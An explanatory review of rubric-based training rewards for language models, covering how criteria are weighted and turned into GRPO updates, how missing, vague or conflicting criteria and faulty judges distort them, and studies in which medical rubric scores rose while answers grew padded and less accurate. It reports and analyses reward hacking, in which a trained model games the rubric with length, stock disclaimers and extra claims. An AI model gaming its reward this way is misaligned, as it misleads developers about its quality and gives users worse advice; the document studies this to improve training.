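# Missing, vague and conflicting criteria in rubrics used as training rewards

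## How does a rubric become a training reward, and how can it fall short?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for marking an answer, each weighted by how much it counts. AI developers now use rubrics to train language models. A second model checks each answer against the list, its verdicts are combined into a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method suits tasks such as medical advice or report writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Because the score depends on the written criteria, gaps and loose wording in them affect what the model learns.

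### Why developers train on rubrics

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers to prompts. Each answer receives a number, the *reward*, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, covers this loop in detail. In mathematics and programming, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the answer with a known one or by running tests. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits such checks with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, but says they work only where a program can cleanly check the outcome.

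Good answers to a question like "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" differ in wording, length and order, so a developer can't score them by matching them against a single correct answer. The developer could ask a second model, the *judge*, for an overall mark out of ten, but judges have known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A rubric breaks the overall mark into small questions, most of which take a yes or a no. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls these yes-or-no criteria atomic, because the judge decides only whether an answer has some property, not how much of it. A developer can then trace a low score to the criterion that caused it.

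### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the medical rubrics that researchers use most often. HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 multi-turn clinical conversations and 48,562 criteria, the work of 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*, an analysis of its contents. Each conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a conversation's score is the sum of its points, including penalties, divided by the maximum possible for that conversation. A single conversation can therefore score below zero, because only the average over all conversations is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

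HealthBench began as a test. Some later studies train on its rubrics, but many more train on something else and use HealthBench for evaluation. It also includes physician-consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps these criteria out of training and uses them as an independent measure. A newer set, HealthBench Professional, adjusts each score for answer length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

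Physicians are expensive, so models write most of the rubrics used in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The writing model saw a reference answer and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. To see how much it mattered who wrote the rubrics, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different rubrics for HealthBench prompts and tested it on held-out prompts. It scored 34.8% with physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics a model wrote using reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics a model wrote without them. This suggests that a model can replace a physician as the rubric writer if it is given a good reference answer.

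Criteria can also come from criticism that people have already written. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026) asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain each grade, then condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria and trained on those. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (*From Feedback to Checklists*, 2025) turned clinicians' free-text complaints about AI-written medical notes, gathered over some 22,000 patient encounters, into 25 yes-or-no questions. They tested each candidate question by rewriting good notes so that they ought to fail it, and dropped the question if the judge caught fewer than 70% of the rewritten notes. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (*Feedback-to-Rubrics*, 2026) similarly derived criteria from reviewers' comments in the margins of drafts. The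 last two groups used their lists to evaluate or revise text and did not train a policy on them.

### From verdicts to one number

Whoever writes the rubric, training needs a single number out of it. Gunjal and colleagues supplied what has become the standard recipe, a normalised weighted sum:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty.

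The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* tells patients on blood pressure medicines to speak to their doctor before taking ibuprofen. *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure*, a study of patients with hypertension, found that NSAIDs, which include ibuprofen, raised systolic pressure by about 2 mmHg compared with acetaminophen (paracetamol), and by 6 mmHg in patients on beta-blockers. A small rubric for the ibuprofen question might contain three criteria: "says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" (weight 5), "advises asking a pharmacist or doctor" (3) and "is clear" (2).

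Suppose the policy writes four answers.

- Answer A gives the warning and the advice, in dense technical language.
- Answer B gives both just as densely, and adds a false claim: that the risk disappears if the patient takes the two tablets an hour apart.
- Answer C is one plain sentence telling the patient to check with a pharmacist first.
- Answer D rambles about painkillers in general before it suggests a pharmacist.

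| Answer | Raises blood pressure (5) | Ask pharmacist or doctor (3) | Is clear (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 0.8 | +0.94 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.8 | +0.94 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.5 | −0.47 |
| D | no | yes | no | 0.3 | −1.41 |

The sum doesn't show which criteria an answer met. Answer C earns 0.5 for its advice and its clarity, but an answer that gave only the warning would also earn 0.5. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) make this a central objection to summed rewards in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, since the policy receives only the total and not the verdict on each criterion.

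In this method, the judge rules on each criterion separately, and fixed weights combine the rulings into a score. Gunjal and colleagues call it *explicit aggregation*. They also tried *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge sees the whole rubric with its importance labels and returns one overall mark from 1 to 10. This judge could mark answer B down for its false claim even though no criterion covers it, but the developer would then have no record of why the mark fell.

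Implicit aggregation did best overall in the experiments. It beat a judge that scored without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may reflect the policy adapting to that judge. This concern doesn't apply to the GPQA-Diamond gain, because those questions have an answer key.

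### From the number to a change in the model

The last column of the table comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the training method in most of the studies on rubric rewards. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (Gunjal and colleagues used 16), and GRPO compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four ibuprofen answers have a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.21, which gives the advantages shown. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on which standard deviation convention a developer picks. The advantages here use the population version. The sample version would shrink them all by the same factor without changing their order.

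An answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage becomes less probable. Every token of an answer shares the same advantage, as Bansal and colleagues stress, so the update raises the probability of the false sentence in answer B along with the sound advice around it. The advantage also depends only on reward differences within the group. All four answers tell the patient to ask a pharmacist or doctor, so that criterion adds 0.3 to every reward and has no effect on the policy update for this prompt.

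A policy learns nothing from a prompt when all the rewards in the group are equal. This is a practical argument for rubrics over pass-or-fail rewards. Bansal and colleagues calculate that a policy that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts at a prompt 43% of the time. In their training runs, rewards differed in 6.5% of groups with pass-or-fail scoring and in 44% with a mixture of rubric and search-quality scores.

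### Counting faults

A rubric can also include penalties. For example, the ibuprofen rubric could also have a fourth criterion, "makes a false claim about the medicine", with weight −4. Researchers handle negative weights in two ways.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts the penalty, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Answer A stays at 0.8 and answer B drops to 0.4. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead give credit for avoiding the fault and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Answer A then scores 12/14, or 0.86, and answer B scores 8/14, or 0.57. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect by wording pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so that an answer without the fault earns the points.

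GRPO removes most of the difference between the two formulas' rewards. Before clipping, each formula is a shifted and rescaled version of the other, and GRPO removes both shift and scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Answer A ends up at +1.60 and answer B at −0.53 under either formula. The results differ when clipping changes a score. An answer that meets none of the positive criteria and makes a false claim would score −0.4, which clipping raises to 0, the same reward as an equally useless answer with no false claims. The formula that gives credit for avoidance rewards the first answer with 0 and the second with 0.29.

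Whether a criterion rewards an answer that "lacks the problem" or penalizes one that "has the problem" matters more when comparing published scores. Changing the first wording to the second would lower the average score even if the answers stayed the same. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning with expert rubrics, therefore also reports a score adjusted for the lowest mark each rubric allows.

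### Missing, vague and conflicting criteria

Answer B ties with answer A at +0.94 under the original three criteria, but adding a criterion about false claims lowers B's score to −0.53. Accuracy is an *unmentioned quality* in the original rubric, meaning that it makes an answer better or worse but no criterion refers to it. Such omissions are hard to prevent because the rubric's author has to foresee what the policy will get wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as when those criteria were included. They attribute this to the difficulty a model has in guessing which errors to warn against when it writes a rubric.

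"Is clear" is a *vague criterion* because its wording leaves open which answers meet it. One judge may fail answer A for its jargon, and another may pass it because the sentences are grammatical. If only answer A gains the two points, its reward rises to 1.0 and the four advantages become +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. One debatable verdict thus changes the size of the update for every answer in the group. "Explains any medical term it uses" would give the judge something to check. Shan and Shao (2026) argue in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that researchers have paid too little attention to the fact that rubrics are ordinary prose, with its ambiguities, as well as terms in an equation.

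*Conflicting criteria* cannot all be met, or meeting one makes another harder to meet. For example, a rubric might include "stays under 40 words", worth two points, and "explains how the risk differs between types of blood pressure tablet", worth four. Few answers will meet both, so under a weighted sum, a policy can gain four points by ignoring the word limit and losing two. This ranks detail above brevity, though the rubric's author may not have meant to. Some researchers replace the plain sum with other rules, such as gates that withhold credit when an answer fails an essential criterion.

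Any of these flaws can lead to *reward hacking*, in which training raises the reward while the answers get worse on what the reward was meant to measure. Most rubrics are also *static*, written before training and not changed during it, so a policy that starts to exploit a flaw early can keep doing so until training ends.

### When the judge is at fault

A well-written criterion can still produce a bad reward if the judge misapplies it. Suppose an answer warns only that ibuprofen "can affect the heart", and the judge marks the criterion about raising blood pressure as met. Because the criterion was clearly worded, the remedy is a better judge. How often such errors happen depends heavily on the model. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on medical answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 82.9% of criteria, and the stronger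 GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. These figures measure agreement with other models, but each of the three frontier models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

Vague wording and careless judging can be hard to tell apart because both lead to disputed verdicts. A fair test is to have several careful readers apply the same criterion to the same answer. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge is wrong. If they disagree with each other, the wording is at least partly the cause.

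Neither result would reveal a missing criterion, because every reader could apply the three ibuprofen criteria correctly and still give answer B a score of 0.8. To detect missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues use *rubric-free judging*, in which strong judges decide which of two answers is better overall without seeing the rubric. If judges with the rubric prefer one answer and judges without it prefer the other, the problem is probably in the list of criteria.

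## What does theory predict for a quality that no criterion mentions?

A quality that no criterion mentions can still change during training. Training makes high-reward answers more probable, which also makes the other traits they share more common. For example, a rubric may not mention accuracy, but accuracy will still rise if high-reward answers tend to be more accurate than the rest, and fall if they tend to be less accurate. A short calculation gives the direction and speed of the change.

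### How training moves a quality outside the reward

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts away from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. Let b be the weight of this penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a proof that exactly one policy maximises the average reward minus b times the KL divergence. It is the starting policy *tilted* by the reward R:

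new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(R/b)

A smaller b gives a stronger tilt, so 1/b measures how hard training pushes. Write t for 1/b and p for an answer's starting probability. The average of any quality q under the tilted policy is then

average q = Σ p·q·exp(tR) / Σ p·exp(tR)

To see how this changes with t, apply the quotient rule. The derivative of the top, divided by the bottom, is the average of R × q under the tilted policy. The derivative of the bottom, divided by itself, is the average of R. So

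d(average q)/dt = average(R × q) − average(R) × average(q) = Cov(R, q)

The covariance is positive when answers with above-average reward tend to have above-average q. If q is R itself, the covariance is the variance of R, which is never negative, so the average reward cannot fall as training pressure increases. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to state that, while a proxy score keeps rising, the true value stalls or falls only when its covariance with the proxy score is zero or negative.

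The ibuprofen question shows the effect if its rubric has only one criterion, "says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure". Here q is 1 for an answer with no false claims and 0 otherwise. Answer A gives the warning and makes no false claims, so its (R, q) is (1, 1). Answer B gives the warning but adds a false claim, so its (R, q) is (1, 0). Answers C and D leave out the warning but make no false claims, so each has (0, 1). We assume the starting policy is equally likely to write each of the four answers.

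| 1/b | Average reward | Share of accurate answers | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.098 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.56 | −0.052 |
| towards infinity | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Accuracy falls, even though the rubric never penalises it, because the only inaccurate answer, B, also contains the warning. In the limit the policy writes A and B equally often, and further training on this rubric would not make it favour either one. Accuracy would instead rise from 0.75 to 1 if the false claim were in D rather than B, and would stay at 0.5 throughout if B and D each contained a false claim.

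The direction can also change during training, because the covariance depends on the current policy. Suppose a thin answer gets a reward of 0 and has usefulness 0, a solid answer gets 1 and has usefulness 1, and a padded answer gets 2 and has usefulness 0.4. If the policy starts out equally likely to give each answer, average usefulness first rises from 0.47 to 0.51 as solid answers replace thin ones, so an early check would suggest that the rubric was helping. Average usefulness then falls towards 0.4 as padded answers replace solid ones.

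The covariance is calculated across answers to the same prompt, so a quality doesn't increase just because it is common on prompts where every answer scores well. Because a rubric reward is a weighted sum of criteria, its covariance with q is the weighted sum of each criterion's covariance with q. A developer who can measure q on a sample of answers can find out which criterion is lowering q.

### What the calculation leaves out

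The calculation covers only behaviour that the starting policy already shows. The tilt multiplies starting probabilities, so a kind of answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but GRPO can only reinforce answers that appear among the few it samples. If a new kind of answer appeared halfway through training, it would be a fifth kind with its own R and q, and it could reverse the result.

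*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls exponential tilting an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In practice, GRPO also rescales rewards within each group and clips its updates, and training stops before reaching the optimum. A more general identity holds despite these differences. Let ω be the ratio of an answer's probability after an update to its probability before. Under the old policy, the average of ω × q equals the new policy's average q, and the average of ω is 1, so the change in average q is Cov(ω, q). *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) includes this result for tilted policies. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for any update and identify it as the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

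Soubki and colleagues first tested the prediction on a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality variable, and they varied the correlation between that variable and a separate trait. GRPO raised the trait when the correlation was positive and lowered it when negative, even though the reward function never changed.

They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test when the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, but not when they had been right 10% or 25% of the time. The covariance estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. This is good evidence that the equation accounts for changes accurately,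 but computing ω requires the updated model, so the equation does not forecast changes, as Soubki and colleagues say. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### How far missing criteria can distort an update

The covariance describes one quality at a time. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) instead bound the total error from all the missing criteria. They assume the true reward U is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some listed in the rubric and some not. The rubric reward R includes only the listed criteria.

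Training follows a gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest. For the true reward this is g_U, the average of s × U, where s is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. For the rubric reward it is g_R, the average of s × R. Let W be the total weight of the unlisted criteria, ignoring signs. Proposition 1 states that

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(average of ‖s‖²) × W

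The proof has four steps.

1. The difference between the gradients is the average of s × Y, where Y = U − R is what the unlisted criteria contribute to an answer's true reward.
2. The average of s over the policy's own answers is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting the average of Y from Y therefore changes nothing.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the result is at most √(average of ‖s‖²) times the standard deviation of Y.
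4. The variance of Y is at most the average of Y², and this is at most W², because each verdict is 0 or 1.

The published proof has two equals signs where step 4 has "at most". Both should be inequalities, though the proposition still holds. The bound could also be halved, because Y lies in an interval of length W and so its standard deviation is at most W/2.

The slack matters in practice. Suppose the only missing criterion is a 4-point penalty for a false claim, and only answer B makes one. The standard deviation of Y across the four answers is then about 1.7, while W is 4. If all four answers made false claims, the standard deviation would be zero. A missing criterion, like a listed one, affects the update only when answers differ on it.

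Rezaei and colleagues illustrate this with a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they count as a merit, and another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. Both get full marks. (Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the supposed merit is an error, and the rubric would miss that too.)

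The bound limits the size of the error but not its direction. A small step along g_R still improves the true reward if the error is shorter than g_R. If the error is longer, the step may help or harm. Checking which case applies requires knowing W, the total weight of criteria that nobody has written down. The proposition also assumes that the listed weights and the judge's verdicts are correct. Rezaei and colleagues use it to motivate a method that adds criteria during training, which they describe as tightening the bound, not recovering the full list. The bound tightens only if the new criteria belong in the true reward and have roughly the right weights.

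### When optimising an incomplete objective does unlimited damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) predicts which way an omitted quality will move by assuming scarcity. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. An AI system indefinitely optimises a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L).

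Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could reduce one of them slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute inside the proxy.

That need not be a disaster if the floors are tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any level one cares to name:

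- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.
- At least one attribute outside the proxy has a low enough floor.

Compactness is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. Without it, the system can maximize some proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions on utility and costs together imply compactness.

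Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two cannot fall below zero, utility ends at about 14. In their simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value, whichever two attributes the system optimises.

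Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a similar argument to AI systems with a fixed budget of effort and conclude that qualities outside the evaluation always get too little effort. They acknowledge that a quality can "free-ride" on effort spent on a related one, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, but they expect this to reduce the shortfall, not eliminate it.

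### Which conditions does rubric training meet?

A rubric that leaves qualities out meets the theorems' condition that the proxy be incomplete, but the other conditions fit less well. Scarcity holds only in part. An answer under a word limit must trade detail against caveats, but a policy that starts out weak can often improve on both. The theorems also require a proxy that keeps rising with each attribute it covers, whereas a yes-or-no criterion adds no further reward once an answer meets it. When every answer in a group has full marks, the rubric gives the policy no incentive to sacrifice more of the unmentioned qualities.

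Floors matter too. On a scale from 0 to 1, "arbitrarily bad" can only mean 0. That could still be a dangerous medical answer.

The penalty for drift limits the damage, but perhaps not by much. If R and q both lie between 0 and 1, their covariance is at most 1/4 in size, so the average of q can't move by more than 1/(4b). With b = 1 that limit is 0.25, and the actual fall in the ibuprofen table was 0.12. With b = 0.1 the limit is 2.5, which is wider than the whole scale, so it adds no constraint. The penalty also applies equally whether drift improves or harms q.

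*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy, so a finite run covers only part of that distance. Whether stopping early helps depends on when the true reward would start to fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised imperfect proxies in small simulated environments and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. In their geometric explanation, early training improves both the proxy and the true reward if they point in roughly the same direction. Once the policy reaches the limit of what is possible in that direction, it must change direction to keep raising the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Their stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it gave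 up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, which is hard to supply for a rubric with unknown gaps.

A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward partway through training also doesn't guarantee that further optimisation is safe. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, glucose control and an Atari game. Five of the nine led to a drop in true reward. Even when this happened, the proxy and the true reward usually stayed positively correlated across a policy's own runs, although the correlation was weaker after training than near the start. A sample of 30 runs from one policy, as they used, reveals little about behaviour that the policy seldom shows.

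The covariance result applies to a rubric-trained language model, but the theorem of unlimited loss does not. The covariance result predicts losses only for qualities that high-reward answers tend to lack.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also derive two remedies. The first is for the system to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility, but a developer would have to protect attributes without having listed them. A KL penalty is a crude version of this remedy. The second is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals, which for rubrics means revising the criteria during training. Utility is sure to rise for a while if each proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the time, and the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. Combining the two remedies, with proxies that pair the most and least valuable attributes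 at the margin, leads to the best possible outcome.

### Why nobody should expect a complete rubric

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue from economics and law that the simplest remedy, listing everything, is out of reach. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every action in every circumstance, and real contracts almost never do. People can't foresee every circumstance, and thinking through and drafting the terms takes effort. Some conduct can't be described unambiguously or verified at reasonable cost. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more.

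Similar reasons apply to rubrics. Rubric writers can't foresee every error, and each extra criterion takes time to write and to judge. A criterion such as "shows sound clinical judgement" may be impossible to check reliably. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

They also draw a lesson from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Paying teachers by test scores can lead them to put less effort into teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a flat salary may work better. Likewise, reducing the weight on an easily checked criterion, or removing it, may improve a rubric. Criteria that high-quality answers tend to fail are candidates for this change, and the covariance identifies them.

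Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply *implied terms*. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover would walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because breaking it would lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A language model has picked up many such norms from human writing before rubric training begins, so it may well start out following them. If the rubric omits a norm, the model can be relied on to keep following it only as long as answers that do so score at least as well as answers that don't.

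## What happened to unmentioned qualities in actual training runs?

In theory, a quality that no criterion mentions should fall during training if high-reward answers tend to lack it. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most detailed test, training a language model on medical and science questions. In medicine, the model's rubric scores rose and its answers became more complete. But strong judge models that did not see the rubrics rated the new answers as less accurate, less relevant and worse overall.

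### Separating gaps in the rubric from errors by the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to distinguish gaps in the rubric from errors by the judge.

The panel of three models measured the training judge's error by marking the same answers against the same rubrics. It looked for gaps in the rubrics by comparing the trained and untrained models' answers to each prompt twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Because the same models judged both times, a reversal in their preference has to come from the difference in their instructions.

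The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained for five passes through the data. The 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts came with model-written rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. Each domain had two runs, one with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B. The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B is the most informative about gaps in the rubric, because that judge agreed closely with the panel. Judge errors had a much larger effect in the GPT-4o-mini runs.

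### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical test prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 of the 500 prompts. They picked different winners on 312 of these, and in 304 of those cases the trained model's answer won only with the rubric.

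The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. They saw every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first. The last column shows the change when the same two models answered HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
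| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges scored the trained model lower overall, by amounts from 0.74 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 1.39 (Gemini 3 Pro), with an average fall of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues also report a fall of 0.95 for this run, which appears to come from GPT-5.4's scores alone.

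The overall figures for the other three runs seem to come from GPT-5.4 as well. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.31 in science, the smallest drop, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons. Completeness improved in all four runs, and the other four dimensions got worse.

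*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same base model and RubricHub data but a different training judge. GPT-5.4, using the rubric-free instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, preferred the trained model in 38.6% of science comparisons, almost the same as before, but in only 3.1% of medical ones. The average medical answer had grown from 2,432 characters to 9,195, close to the 2,000-token limit in training. Some answers may therefore have stopped mid-sentence, which would make them lose more often.

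### What the criteria rewarded

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Over half of that went to specific statements of fact, and the rest to lists of items, topics, safety disclaimers and matters of style. Criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. The rubrics therefore did mention accuracy, but gave it little weight.

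During training, the share of "include this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria for safety disclaimers showed the largest gain, 34.9 percentage points, and a stock sentence about seeing a doctor often satisfies them. Criteria for specific statements of fact, which require knowledge, gained 12.5 points.

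Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the imbalance arises because good content is easier to list than possible faults. A policy trained on such a list can raise its reward by adding material, and loses little reward if some of it is wrong or irrelevant.

The answers changed as this explanation predicts. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and they made more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues then followed 200 prompts through eight checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). When a prompt's answers met more of the "include this" criteria, they also tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was not correlated with meeting these criteria (−0.01).

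This suggests that the policy made more false claims mainly because it made more claims of every kind. It also affects how to read the fall in factual correctness, because the judges were instructed to base that score on the number of errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5 and one with three or four gets a 3, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate will score lower. Counting errors is reasonable for medical advice, since a single false statement can do harm, but the lower score doesn't show that a larger share of the model's claims were false.

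### The same model on HealthBench

HealthBench offers a check on these results because physicians wrote its criteria and the policy didn't train on them. Criteria about faults carry 22.5% of HealthBench's weight, and criteria for including something carry 76.1%. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but its rubric-free rating fell by 0.24. A developer who looked only at HealthBench would have counted the training as a success.

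The two judging methods agreed on 58.5% of HealthBench prompts with a clear winner, compared with 27.8% of RubricHub prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics. Those rubrics could explain the better agreement, because judges using them take more account of faults. But they can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less, since those judges never saw the HealthBench rubrics and the policy never trained on them. The ratings more likely fell less because the answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

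### How much depends on the judges' preferences?

The rubric-free judges in this study worked from instructions that favour short, accurate answers. Conciseness and relevance are two of the five dimensions, and an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong should score below a shorter one that is fully accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with human experts only on whether an answer met a given criterion. They did not check whether people would share the panel's overall preference for the untrained model.

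Ryu and colleagues found that one policy's win rate depended heavily on the judge's instructions. They trained this policy on a reward that combined the rubric score with a list of possible faults, written for each prompt before training. Its answers were 2.8 times as long as the untrained model's, and it won 20.7% of medical comparisons under the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues. Under instructions from Rezaei and colleagues, it won 88.6%. Ryu and colleagues don't report this second test for the policy trained on the plain rubric reward, so it is unclear whether the reversal in medicine would hold under different instructions.

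The choice of judge model can matter as much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately in four domains, with three runs in each, and had two models judge the results without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
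| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. Both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse in every domain. The case for harm is strongest in medicine. Both judges preferred the untrained model there, and the model's score on physician-consensus criteria it hadn't trained on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model graded the answers against those criteria, but physicians had decided what the criteria should require.

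### Length and self-praise in other studies

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on static rubrics written by people, then tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge model chooses between its answer and another model's answer to the same prompt. The win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long, went from 28.2% to 28.0%.

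Almost all of the apparent improvement therefore came with extra length. Some of that length may have been useful, since covering more ground often takes more words, and the adjustment removes credit for good additions as well as padding. Even so, raw win rates can mislead, because a rubric-free judge that scores long answers higher can hide the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

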